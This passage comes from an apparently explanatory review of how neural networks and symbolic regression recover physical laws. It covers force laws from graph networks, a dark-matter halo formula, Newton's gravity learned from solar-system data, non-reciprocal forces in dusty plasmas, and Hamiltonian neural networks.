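This is almost exactly (0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*)(1 − 1/*r*), which is zero at the springs' rest length of 1 and changes sign there, as the force does. For the free network on the 1/*r* law in three dimensions, the formula was

(0.041 + *m*₂*k*)/*r*, where *k* is 0.021 if Δ*z* is positive and 0.067 otherwise.

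This formula is wrong, but the error is easy to overlook because the strength of the true force is also proportional to *m*₂/*r*. The formula jumps between two positive values, while a component of the force has to vary smoothly with the sender's direction and change sign when the sender moves to the opposite side.

When a search fails, the cause may be the network or the search. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) separates the two by first running PySR on values calculated from the true law, an energy that depends on three particles at once. PySR recovered the coefficients to within 0.0001, so a later failure would have pointed to the network. On the trained network, PySR found the right dependence on angles and distance, with an R² of about 1. The formula also contained an extra constant, which has no physical effect because only changes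 in energy produce forces.

The recovered formula can be a numerical scheme rather than a law of nature. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to a network trained on heat flow and recovers a standard scheme that divides space into cells and updates each cell from its neighbours.

### A new formula for dark matter

These force laws were already known, but Cranmer and colleagues had no known formula to compare with when they predicted the density around clumps of dark matter, called halos. They predicted the overdensity *δ*, which is the amount by which the local density exceeds the average, divided by the average. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, and the network received each halo's mass, position and velocity.

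The L1 network used only one message component, so two searches were enough, one for the message and one for the node function. With the fitted constants, the combined formula is

*δ* = −0.156 + *e*/(3.80 + 0.0809*M*),

*e* = Σⱼ (0.438 + *M*ⱼ)/(7.06 + (15.5*d*ⱼ)^20.3),

where *M* is the halo's own mass, and *M*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ are the mass and distance of neighbour *j*. Its mean absolute error was 0.0882. A hand-made formula, based on the total mass within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121, and predicting the same value for every halo gave 0.421. A similar formula that used velocities instead of masses reached 0.120, about as good as the hand-made one. This could be useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses.

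Cranmer and colleagues explain the sum by saying that nearer halos should have more influence, but the exponent of 20.3 suggests something closer to a cutoff. A neighbour's weight stays nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops steeply. At 10% less than the distance where the weight is half its maximum, it is 89% of the maximum, and at 10% more it is 13%. The hand-made formula also has a sharp cutoff, which is natural here because the target is a density smoothed over a fixed radius.

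The improvement probably comes from the other differences. The new formula gives each neighbour some weight regardless of its mass, and its cutoff distance is fitted. It also predicts a lower overdensity for a heavier halo in the same surroundings, whereas the hand-made formula predicts a higher one. It has seven fitted constants, compared with three in the hand-made formula. Overfitting is unlikely with so many halos, but a hand-made formula with a fitted radius would have been a fairer comparison.

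To test generalization, they removed all halos with *δ* above 1, which made up 20% of the data, and repeated the whole procedure. The search found a formula of the same form.

| Mean absolute error | Halos used for training | Denser, held-out halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the halos it had seen, but its error more than doubled on denser ones, while the formula's error rose by only 10%. Rufolo and colleagues distilled the network that converts CAMEL's weights into a robot arm's physical parameters, and report that the resulting formulas also still worked outside the training range.

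### What a formula proves about the network

The dark-matter result is good evidence that the formula describes halos, but weaker evidence that it describes what the network computed. The formula and the network had different errors on the dense halos, so the formula is not an exact copy of the network. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data, so its accuracy no longer depended on the network.

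Fitting a formula to a message component shows only that the two agree on the recorded examples. The formula could perfectly describe variation that the node function does not use. A stricter test is to replace the message function with formulas for all its components and run the rest of the network unchanged. If the predictions remain accurate, the formulas contain the information the node function needs. Cranmer and colleagues include this substitution in their method, but for the force laws they report only the formulas and not the accuracy after substitution.

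Tan and colleagues tested replacing part of a neural network with formulas on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions. They used a random linear map to turn the system's three variables into ten observed ones. Their network compressed these to three latents, computed each latent's rate of change, and converted these into rates of change for the ten observed variables. When they replaced the middle step with formulas, the mean squared error on later data from the same trajectory rose from 8.2 to 15.7. Retraining the outer layers lowered it to 12.7. All three errors are tiny compared with the variance of about 8,600. On 200 trajectories with new starting points, both versions with formulas were more accurate than the original network.

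Even so, the formulas were not the Lorenz equations. Two of the three contain products of three variables, whereas the Lorenz equations contain products of at most two. Linear mixing of the latents would change the equations' coefficients but could not add higher-degree terms. Tan and colleagues attribute the differences to the arbitrary coordinates and to the network's imperfect approximation of the dynamics. A formula can therefore replace the component successfully on the tested data without being the true law.

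Substitution also needs to be compared with deletion, because the network may hardly need the replaced component. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads in language models with short computer programs. An attention head determines how much each word draws on other words in the text. They started with the heads that the programs imitated best, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Programs of the wrong type made predictions much worse within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. But in one model, TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them with the right programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. For those heads, the small loss after substitution is weak evidence that the programs were right.

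An accurate graph network needs its messages as a whole, but a single component of a long message could still be dispensable in this way.

Another approach makes the network itself a readable formula throughout training. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) builds the network from units that gradually change between functions such as exponentials, sine waves and power laws. A further step is needed to shorten the formula.

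### Latents that are distorted versions of a quantity

All these searches assume that the quantity the network learns is a simple function of the inputs. That is reasonable for messages, because summing them favours linear transformations of the force, but other latents can be harder to express as formulas. A latent might contain the energy *g* only as *f* = *φ*(*g*), where *φ* is a complicated invertible function. A search for *f* would then have to find *φ* as well as *g*.

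Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, remove *φ* by comparing gradients. The gradient lists how fast a function changes with each input, and by the chain rule

∇*f* = *φ*′(*g*)∇*g*.

At any point, *φ*′(*g*) is a single number, so the distortion changes the gradient's length but not its direction, apart from a possible reversal. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the distortion. For example, if an oscillator has *g* = *x*² + *v*² and the latent stores *g*³, then at *x* = 3 and *v* = 4 the gradient of *g* is (6, 8) and that of the latent is (11,250, 15,000). Both become (0.6, 0.8) when divided by their lengths. The search can therefore look for a formula whose normalized gradients match the latent's, without having to find the cube. An earlier version of the method (2024) did the same for networks that sort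 inputs into classes.

Patel and Wetzel tested this on networks that compress each input to one number. For the mechanical systems, they trained the network to give similar numbers to points on the same trajectory and different numbers to points on different ones. This favours a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory, such as energy. These numbers were mostly nonlinear functions of the known quantities, so an ordinary search could have struggled. In all 12 tests, which also included angular momentum and properties of matrices, the list of candidates contained a correct formula.

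The tests do not fully show how well the method works when the answer is unknown, because Patel and Wetzel reported the candidate closest to the known answer. They note that this was often the candidate with the steepest drop in error, which the usual selection rule would have picked, but they do not say how often. Sometimes the network had learned only a polynomial approximation, which they fixed by training on a wider range of data.

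Gradient matching also cannot distinguish the energy from its square or its logarithm, so the choice between them depends on simplicity. It cannot separate quantities that share a latent either. If a latent contains a distorted sum of two planets' angles, gradient matching could at best recover the sum.

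## Force laws learned from observed planets and dusty plasmas

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues learned their force laws from simulations in which they had chosen the forces and knew every particle's mass. Two later studies used similar networks on real objects of unknown mass. One rediscovered Newton's law of gravity from the motion of the solar system. The other measured the forces between dust particles in an ionized gas, forces for which nobody had an exact formula.

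### A graph network for the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 31 bodies: the Sun, the eight planets and the 22 moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. They took positions and velocities from NASA's Horizons system at half-hour intervals from January 1980 to January 2013, and calculated accelerations from the changes in velocity. They trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and validated on the last three.

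The network predicts each body's acceleration as follows:

1. Each body *i* has a trainable number *mᵢ*, which is the same at all times.
2. For each of the 465 pairs, the message function takes the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them, and computes a vector *eᵢⱼ*. One body receives this vector and the other receives its negative.
3. The network adds up the vectors each body receives and divides by the body's number: *âᵢ* = (Σⱼ *eᵢⱼ*)/*mᵢ*.

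Dividing by the mass *mᵢ* follows Newton's second law, and reversing the sign follows his third. Han and colleagues' PIG'N'PI also divides by mass, but it needs the masses as input. In this model, gradient descent adjusts the masses together with the network's weights.

The third law makes these numbers masses. Without it, the message function could multiply everything it sends to Jupiter by 7 while Jupiter's number also became 7 times larger, and no prediction would change. Under the third law, the vector that Jupiter receives from the Sun also determines the vector that the Sun receives from Jupiter, so multiplying it by 7 would make Jupiter's pull on the Sun 7 times too strong and the Sun's predicted motion wrong.

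### The degeneracy between mass and force

The third law does not prevent a change that affects every body equally. Under Newton's law of gravity, two bodies at distance *r* attract each other with the force

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

so body 1 accelerates by *Gm*₂/*r*² and body 2 by *Gm*₁/*r*². If every mass is *k* times larger and *G* is *k* times smaller, the factors cancel in both accelerations, but the force is *k* times larger. The table shows this for a star and a planet at a distance of 5. The numbers are close to those for the Sun and Jupiter, in units of solar masses, years and the distance between Earth and the Sun.

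| | Original | Both masses doubled, *G* halved | Only the planet's mass doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Star's mass | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Planet's mass | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Force | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Planet's acceleration | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Star's acceleration | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |

The first two columns of numbers give the same accelerations and therefore the same orbits, so orbital data cannot distinguish them. Orbits determine the product of *G* and each mass, and therefore the ratios between masses, but not *G* or any mass separately. Lemos and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the Sun's number at 1, which amounts to choosing a unit of mass.

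The last column shows why some masses are hard to learn even then. Doubling the planet's mass doesn't change the planet's own acceleration and changes the star's motion only very slightly. The network can therefore estimate a body's mass only from that body's effect on others.

### The formula and the masses

The network's predicted accelerations had a mean squared relative error of about 0.2% on the validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5%. The orbits that Lemos and colleagues calculated from these accelerations began to deviate from the true ones after several months.

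They then ran the symbolic regression program PySR on the message function, using 500 examples that the network had not seen in training. The program could combine the learned masses, the displacement and the distance by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than 100 million candidates, the one with the best score was

***F*** = −*Gm*₁*m*₂***r***/*r*³,

where ***r*** is the displacement. This is Newton's law of gravity, and the fitted *G* was close to the true value. The formula contains both masses, whereas the messages in Cranmer and colleagues' gravity simulations left out the receiver's mass. The difference follows from the design. This network always divides by the receiver's mass, so the message has to contain it.

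Lemos and colleagues also replaced the message function with the formula. With the masses the network had already learned, the formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. They then retrained the masses and *G* with the formula in place. The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. Accuracy probably improved because the masses no longer had to compensate for errors in a flexible message function.

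The percentages may understate the errors for light bodies, because they may refer to the logarithms of the masses. The network stores each mass as a logarithm, and Lemos and colleagues also plot logarithms. If the percentages do refer to logarithms, a 9.1% error for a moon with 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's mass would mean its mass was wrong by a factor of 8, and a 1.6% error would mean a factor of 1.4.

The errors were largest for bodies with little gravitational influence on the others, as the degeneracy calculation would predict. Mercury and Venus have no moons, the moons of Mars were too small to be in the data set, and Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid are light moons that barely affect their neighbours. Across all bodies, the correlation between error and gravitational influence, both on logarithmic scales, was −0.64 before the formula replaced the message function and −0.87 afterwards.

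### What the design and the data supplied

Lemos and colleagues made other assumptions besides Newton's second and third laws. Their network receives only displacements, so its predictions cannot depend on where the solar system is. They also rotated the whole system at random at every training step, which favours a law without a preferred direction. Under such a law, the force between two bodies must point along the line between them, because turning the pair around that line changes nothing. The size of the force can then depend only on the two masses and the distance, which leaves a single function of these three numbers to learn.

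They do not determine that function, since springs satisfy all of them too. Data were still needed to establish that the force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance. But much of classical mechanics was in place before training started. *From Kepler to Newton: Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) criticizes "AI physicist" models, including this one, for relying on assumptions that "bake in" the physics. It contrasts them with general-purpose transformers, which can predict orbits well without learning the force.

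Lemos and colleagues had acknowledged much of this. They write that the rediscovery was possible only because of such assumptions, and that spherical coordinates and logarithmic units made learning easier. They also argue that no method can discover a theory without some constraints, and they present theirs as a tool for scientists rather than a replacement for them. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the method found a force law only within a framework that people supplied.

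Another problem is that the planetary data already incorporate a law of gravity before any network is trained on them. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021), in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, describe how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory produces its tables of planetary positions. It calculates orbits step by step from assumed forces and fits them to observations from the ground and from space. Folkner, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe the same procedure for an earlier edition.

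The data used by Lemos and colleagues give positions every half hour for 33 years, so they are more likely to be points on calculated curves than individual measurements, although the paper calls them real and noisy. The training data therefore lacked the gaps and errors of raw measurements, and the network may have recovered the law used to calculate them. The study is not entirely circular, because a badly wrong law of gravity would not have fitted the observations.

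### Dust particles in a plasma

Dust in a plasma is a harder test because the data come directly from a camera. A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have split into ions and electrons. Dust particles in it collect electrons, so they become negatively charged and repel one another. The plasma weakens this repulsion with distance, an effect called screening.

In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025; first version 2023) studied plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, floating a few millimetres above an electrode in argon. Each of the five experiments had between 9 and 18 particles of different sizes. A magnet in the electrode made the ions swirl, which kept the particles moving. The motion mattered because a network can learn how a force depends on distance only if the distances vary. Smaller groups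 tended to form rotating crystals, in which the distances between particles barely change.

A sheet of laser light swept through the particles 200 times a second while a camera took about 40 images per sweep. The images gave each particle's position to within 0.05 mm horizontally and 0.1 mm vertically. Yu and colleagues modelled only the horizontal motion, because the forces that hold the particles at their height are about 100 times stronger than the other forces and would have required faster recording.

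### Separate parts for pair forces, outside forces and drag

The model predicts a particle's horizontal acceleration as the sum of three terms:

*aᵢ* = Σⱼ *fᵢⱼnᵢⱼ* + *uᵢ* − *γᵢvᵢ*.

Here *fᵢⱼ* is the force from particle *j* divided by the mass of particle *i*, and *nᵢⱼ* is the horizontal direction from *j* to *i*. The outside force *uᵢ*, also divided by the mass, comes from electric fields and the ion flow. The last term is drag from the gas, which is proportional to the velocity *vᵢ*. Each term has its own small neural network, with its own inputs:

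| Network | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair force | Horizontal distance, both heights, both average heights | *fᵢⱼ* |
| Outside force | Position and average height | Two components of *uᵢ* |
| Drag | Average height | *γᵢ* |

Each particle's average height over the whole recording stands in for its size, since heavier particles float lower. The networks receive no masses or charges.

Calculating accelerations from measured positions requires differentiating twice, which amplifies the measurement errors. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues multiply the equation of motion by a smooth bump function 0.08 seconds wide and integrate over time. Integration by parts then moves the derivatives from the positions to the bump function, whose derivatives are known exactly.

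On data held back from training, R² ranged from 0.991 to 0.996 across the five experiments. Yu and colleagues point out that this shows that the sum of the three terms is right, but not that each term is.

Different combinations of pair force and outside force could give the same predictions. Suppose the pair network adds to the force between every two particles a repulsion of *k* times the distance between them. For *N* particles, the extra pushes on one particle add up to *kN* times its displacement from the average position of all the particles. If that average position hardly moves, the outside force can cancel the pushes with an equal pull towards it.

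Yu and colleagues reduced such overlaps by giving each network only the inputs it needed. The pair network, for example, receives the distance between two particles but not their horizontal positions. This cannot rule out every overlap, so they also needed to check the individual terms.

### Forces that are not equal and opposite

Ions streaming down towards the electrode gather beneath each particle, forming a positively charged region called an ion wake. The wake of a higher particle attracts a lower one, but the lower particle's wake is too far down to attract the higher one as strongly. The forces between the particles are therefore non-reciprocal, meaning not equal and opposite. Newton's third law still holds for the whole system, because the plasma carries the missing momentum.

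For two nearly identical particles 0.15 mm apart in height, the learned force on the higher one was about twice the force on the lower one at the shortest horizontal distance. At a height difference of 0.3 mm, the lower particle was attracted instead of repelled. Physicists had predicted both effects, but the design did not impose either, since the pair network can give any value for the force in each direction.

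Theory predicts that particles at equal heights exert reciprocal forces on each other. Yu and colleagues confirm this for the same two particles, but the network's design almost guarantees this result. When two particles have the same height and nearly the same average height, swapping them hardly changes the network's inputs, so its outputs must be nearly equal too.

A pair of particles of different sizes provides a better test. If the forces on particles 1 and 3 are equal, then *m*₁*f*₁₃ = *m*₃*f*₃₁, so scaling one curve by the ratio of the masses should make it match the other at every distance. The curves did match when one was scaled by a factor of 2.6.

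### Two estimates of each mass

To estimate every particle's mass and charge, Yu and colleagues fitted the learned forces at equal heights to a standard formula for screened repulsion:

*mᵢfᵢⱼ* = (*qᵢqⱼ*/4π*ε*₀*ρ*)(1/*ρ* + 1/*λ*) e^(−*ρ*/*λ*).

Here *qᵢ* and *qⱼ* are the charges, *ρ* is the horizontal distance, *λ* is the screening length, and *ε*₀ is a physical constant. When *λ* is small, the force fades quickly with distance.

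This fit has the same kind of degeneracy as the solar system fit. Dividing every mass by four and every charge by two leaves *qᵢqⱼ*/*mᵢ* unchanged, and therefore all the accelerations too. Yu and colleagues therefore set the average mass of the largest type of particle to 1.65 nanograms, the value implied by the manufacturer's diameter of 12.8 micrometres. This fixes the scale, as setting the Sun's mass to 1 does for the solar system.

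The drag network provides another estimate. According to Epstein's law, drag in a thin gas depends on a particle's diameter *d* and the gas pressure *P*:

*γ* = 12.2*P*/*d*,

with *d* in micrometres, *P* in pascals and *γ* in units per second. The diameter and the density of the plastic then give the mass. At 1 pascal, *γ* should be 0.95 for the largest particles and 1.53 for the smallest, which are 8 micrometres wide. Because mass grows with the cube of the diameter, an error of 10% in *γ* changes the estimated mass by roughly 30%, so agreement between the estimates is a demanding test.

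Yu and colleagues found that the two estimates agreed very closely in all five experiments. This is strong evidence that the model separated drag from the pair forces, since one estimate depends on how the gas slows a particle and the other on how particles repel each other.

The estimates are not fully independent. The networks trained together on the same recordings, and both used average height to represent size, so they were likely to agree somewhat on which particles are heavier. The common scale of the masses from the pair forces also came from the manufacturer, so the agreement on mass ratios is the most informative part of the result.

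### Unexpected charges and screening lengths

In the simplest theory, the screening length depends only on the plasma, so it should be the same for every pair at a given height. Yu and colleagues had to let it vary between pairs to get good fits. The fitted lengths differed by almost a factor of 3 and were larger for larger particles.

They also found an unexpected relation between charge and mass. Standard theory predicts that all particles at the same height have the same electric potential, so charge should be proportional to diameter, or to *m*^(1/3). The measured exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. With these exponents, a particle with four times the mass of another has about 1.5 to 3 times the charge, compared with a predicted 1.6.

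The fitting method itself could have produced these deviations. To test this, Yu and colleagues simulated particles with ion wakes, outside forces, charges proportional to *m*^(1/3) and a screening length that did not depend on size. Their method recovered the masses and charges well, but the wakes lowered the fitted screening length, *λ*, by 35%. They warn that *λ* needs careful interpretation because it partly reflects the wakes. They also note that the formula leaves visible systematic errors even where the fit is good.

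The simulation makes it less likely that a fitting error explains the charges, but it covers only the effects Yu and colleagues included. The dependence on pressure is also less certain than the deviation, because the five experiments used only three pressures, between 0.75 and 1.2 pascals, and other plasma conditions varied too. Yu and colleagues have no explanation for the high exponents. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious candidate, but they should lower the exponent below one third, not raise it.

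### A known law and an unknown one

The solar-system study tests the method on a problem with a known answer. It shows that a graph network can learn masses and a force law together, and that the resulting formula can replace the network and predict more accurately. But because the researchers knew the answer, they could choose assumptions and coordinates that suited it.

The dust experiments had no known correct force law to compare with, so the evidence comes from consistency between different measurements, which is closer to how physicists study an unknown system. The result is also less complete. Yu and colleagues can evaluate the learned force at any distance and height covered by the data, but the formula they fitted to it is only an approximation.

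In eScienceCommons' *AI reveals new physics in dusty plasma* (2025), Justin Burton, a senior author of the study, says the method "is not a black box". This is fair in that every prediction passes through three terms with known physical roles, which researchers can plot and test separately. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) describes the work as one of relatively few uses of AI to discover new physical laws. The evidence supports the more modest claim that the work precisely measured effective forces and found deviations from simplified theories that still need an explanation.

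The two studies also treat Newton's third law in opposite ways. Lemos and colleagues imposed it on every pair before training, and without it their trainable numbers would not have been masses. Yu and colleagues could not impose it on the dust particles, because a network restricted to equal and opposite forces could not have represented a pair in which one force was twice the other. After training, they assumed the law only for particles at equal heights and checked the resulting masses against the drag. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) warns that strong physical assumptions make networks easier to interpret but risk building in incorrect or incomplete physics. Imposing the third law on every pair of dust particles would have built in incorrect physics.

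## Hamiltonian networks and learned energy

The solar-system and dust networks learned a force for each pair of bodies. If a system loses no energy, its whole motion also follows from a single function, the Hamiltonian, which usually gives the total energy for any positions and momenta. A Hamiltonian neural network learns this function. Of the designs covered so far, it constrains the learned quantity most tightly, but only if given the right kind of data.

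### Hamilton's equations

For a mass *m* on a spring with constant *k*, the Hamiltonian is

*H*(*x*, *p*) = ½*kx*² + *p*²/(2*m*),

where *x* is the displacement from rest and *p* = *mv* is the momentum. The first term is the potential energy and the second is the kinetic energy. Hamilton's equations give the motion:

d*x*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*x*.

Suppose a 2 kg mass on a spring with a constant of 8 N/m has a displacement of 0.5 m and a momentum of 3 kg·m/s. Its potential energy is 1 joule and its kinetic energy is 2.25 joules, for a total of 3.25 joules. The first equation gives *p*/*m* = 1.5, so the mass moves outwards at 1.5 m/s. The second gives −*kx* = −4, so the spring pulls it back with a force of 4 newtons. At that moment, the potential energy rises at 6 joules per second and the kinetic energy falls at the same rate, so the total doesn't change. A system with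 more coordinates has one such pair of equations for each coordinate.

### One scalar in place of the formula

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, replaced the formula for *H* with a neural network. It works like this:

1. The network receives the positions and momenta and outputs one number, *Ĥ*.
2. Automatic differentiation, which training already uses to find out how the error depends on the weights, gives the derivatives of *Ĥ* with respect to the inputs.
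3. Hamilton's equations turn these derivatives into predicted rates of change.
4. Training compares the predictions with the rates in the data, using the loss

‖∂*Ĥ*/∂*p* − d*x*/d*t*‖ + ‖∂*Ĥ*/∂*x* + d*p*/d*t*‖.

The data contain no energies. To predict a whole trajectory, a numerical solver follows the predicted rates from a starting state.

The network conserves *Ĥ* along such a trajectory, as the chain rule shows:

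d*Ĥ*/d*t* = (∂*Ĥ*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) + (∂*Ĥ*/∂*p*)(d*p*/d*t*)

= (∂*Ĥ*/∂*x*)(∂*Ĥ*/∂*p*) − (∂*Ĥ*/∂*p*)(∂*Ĥ*/∂*x*) = 0.

The proof depends only on how the network computes the motion, so it holds even for random weights before training. Conservation of *Ĥ* is therefore not evidence that *Ĥ* is the energy.

The proof also assumes continuous time, but a solver takes finite steps. For a spring with *k* = *m* = 1, the simplest solver multiplies the energy by 1.01 at every 0.1-second step, so after 100 steps the energy is 2.7 times its starting value. Greydanus and colleagues used a much more accurate solver. Solvers designed for Hamiltonian systems, such as the leapfrog method, also avoid this steady growth.

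SciNet's decoder receives the values of the latents, but a Hamiltonian network's predictions depend on the slopes of *Ĥ* around the current state, not on the value of *Ĥ*. Many states of the spring have an energy of 3.25 joules but move differently, so no decoder could predict the motion from the energy alone. The bottleneck in a Hamiltonian network is instead the requirement that all its predictions be slopes of the same function.

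### What determines the learned energy

If the network predicts the correct rates everywhere in a connected region of states, *Ĥ* and *H* have the same derivatives there, so the network has learned the energy up to an added constant. In *On Learning Hamiltonian Systems from Data*, Bertalan, Dietrich and colleagues (2019) fix this constant by setting the value of *Ĥ* at one state.

This is a stronger guarantee than Patel and Wetzel had for their networks, which could learn any invertible function of the energy. The square of the energy is also conserved, but using it as the Hamiltonian would make the spring in the example move 6.5 times too fast. The rates also distinguish energy from any other conserved quantities a system has. A planet's angular momentum is conserved, for example, but using it as the Hamiltonian would make every planet circle the Sun at the same angular speed, whatever its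 distance.

Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation*, use a Hamiltonian network as a first step in finding the other conserved quantities. They warn that the learned Hamiltonian is inaccurate where there are no data, as Bertalan and colleagues saw with a simulated pendulum. A gap in the data can also separate two regions, such as those where the pendulum swings back and forth and where it goes over the top. The additive constant in the learned energy may then differ between the regions, which would make energy comparisons across the gap unreliable.

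The guarantee requires canonical coordinates, which are positions and momenta for which Hamilton's equations hold. If the network for the 2 kg mass received velocity instead of momentum, the function that gives the correct rates would be 2*x*² + ½*v*². This function is the energy divided by the mass, so in the example state it equals 1.625, half the energy.

Bertalan and colleagues explain that if the network also has to learn the coordinates, it can recover the original positions and momenta only up to a symplectic transformation and a constant scaling. For one position *x* and one momentum *p*, a symplectic transformation is one that preserves areas in the (*x*, *p*) plane. For example, it can replace (*x*, *p*) with (*p*, −*x*) or add any smooth function of *x* to *p*. The scaling multiplies *Ĥ* by a constant, and in their experiments the sign of *Ĥ* could also flip.

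Friction breaks the guarantee in a different way. A damped spring spirals towards rest, which no Hamiltonian network can reproduce, because its motion preserves areas in the plane of *x* and *p* while friction shrinks them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics*, a survey, describe a dissipative version with a second learned function, *D*:

d*x*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* + ∂*D*/∂*x* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*x* + ∂*D*/∂*p*.

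This version can fit the spiral, but the data no longer determine *H*, even up to a constant. Adding *cxp* to *H* and *c*(*p*² − *x*²)/2 to *D* leaves both equations unchanged for any number *c*. To recover the energy, the researcher has to restrict *D*, for example to drag proportional to the momentum.

### The original experiments

Greydanus and colleagues compared their network with a baseline of similar size that outputs the rates of change directly. The table gives the error in the predicted rates on test data and the mean squared difference between true and predicted energy along simulated trajectories.

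| System | Test loss, baseline | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, baseline | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.00038 |
| Ideal pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Real pendulum | 0.0022 | 0.0060 | 0.39 | 0.014 |
| Two bodies | 0.000030 | 0.0000028 | 0.063 | 0.000039 |
| Pendulum in pixels | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0093 | 0.00015 |

On the spring, the two networks had almost the same test loss, probably because noise in the data accounted for most of it. But the baseline's typical energy error was about 0.4, compared with about 0.02 for the Hamiltonian network, on a system with energies between 0.2 and 1. The baseline's trajectories spiralled inwards although the spring had no friction. The Hamiltonian network's trajectories have to follow the contour lines of *Ĥ*, which are closed loops around the rest state, so small errors cannot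 add up to a steady loss of energy. On the ideal pendulum, the Hamiltonian network improved the energy error by less than a factor of two.

The real pendulum data came from a single recording that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published in 2009. The pendulum had a little friction, which the Hamiltonian network cannot represent, and the network's test loss was almost three times the baseline's. An unusually high loss can therefore be a sign that a system does not conserve energy. The network's energy error was still 28 times lower than the baseline's, because constant energy is a good approximation when friction is weak.

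On the two-body data, which were near-circular orbits of equal masses, the Hamiltonian network did better on both measures. With three bodies, both networks performed poorly, with test losses of 0.38 and 0.49 and uncertainties about as large as the values. But the energy error was 110 for the baseline and 0.042 for the Hamiltonian network, so a network can conserve energy well while predicting the wrong positions.

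These energy errors measure the simulated trajectories, not how closely *Ĥ* matches the energy as a function of the state. Greydanus and colleagues use plots to compare the two functions. For the first three systems, *Ĥ* had the same scale as the energy and differed from it by a constant, as expected from the uniqueness argument.

### A pendulum seen only in pixels

In the last experiment, the network received only images, not positions or momenta. The images showed a pendulum that swung up to 30° to each side. The input was two successive frames of 28 × 28 pixels, because a single frame does not show how fast the pendulum is moving. An encoder compressed the frames into two latents, the Hamiltonian network predicted how the latents change, and a decoder turned the latents back into images.

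The training loss combined the Hamiltonian loss on the latents, the error in the reconstructed images, and a penalty that pushed the second latent towards the rate of change of the first. Greydanus and colleagues added this penalty to make the latents behave like a position and a momentum.

This penalty does more than it may seem to. Suppose that training satisfies all three losses exactly, and that the first latent is some function *f* of the angle *θ*. The second latent is then the first one's rate of change, so Hamilton's first equation requires *Ĥ* to be half the square of the second latent plus a function of the first. By Hamilton's second equation, the first latent's acceleration can depend only on its own value. But the chain rule gives this acceleration as

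*f*′(*θ*) d²*θ*/d*t*² + *f*″(*θ*)(d*θ*/d*t*)²,

and the last term depends on the speed unless *f*″ is zero. The latent must therefore be the angle up to scale and shift, and *Ĥ* is proportional to the energy, apart from a constant.

Without the assumption that the first latent depends only on the angle, the latents could instead hold the angle and speed that the pendulum will have a tenth of a second later, which satisfy the same equations. *Ĥ* would be unaffected, since the energy is the same at both times. In this case the energy is easier to identify than the coordinates it depends on.

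The trained network satisfies the losses only approximately, and Greydanus and colleagues supported the match with plots. They also intervened on the latents, moving them up the gradient of *Ĥ* for a while before letting the simulation continue. The trajectory settled on a larger loop, as it should for a pendulum with more energy.

Bertalan and colleagues trained a similar network on images in which the pendulum left a fading trail, so one image was enough to show its speed. A common failure was that *Ĥ* became constant. A constant is always conserved, and if the encoder also keeps the latents fixed over time, Hamilton's equations hold trivially. This solution is impossible when the researcher supplies positions and momenta that change. Bertalan and colleagues added a penalty for a constant *Ĥ*, and the resulting function resembled the true energy "at least in broad strokes".

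### Energy split between particles and pairs

A Hamiltonian network with many inputs gives the total energy but does not show how each particle or interaction contributes. Cranmer and colleagues therefore combined it with a graph network. Their flattened Hamiltonian graph network computes

*Ĥ* = Σᵢ *H*self(*i*) + Σᵢⱼ *H*pair(*i*, *j*),

where *H*self takes the features of one particle and *H*pair those of two. Both functions output a single number. Hamilton's equations then give the motion of every particle from the derivatives of the total. Because each message is already one number, the network needs no further restriction to keep messages short.

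Cranmer and colleagues trained the Hamiltonian network on the same simulations as their force networks. In three dimensions, its prediction error for springs was 0.010, compared with 0.090 for the best force network. Its error for charges was higher than the best force network's, at 3.5 compared with 0.94.

Using symbolic regression, they obtained this pair energy for the charges:

*H*pair ≈ 0.0019*q*₁*q*₂/*r* − 0.0112 − 0.00143*q*₁ − 0.00112*q*₁*q*₂.

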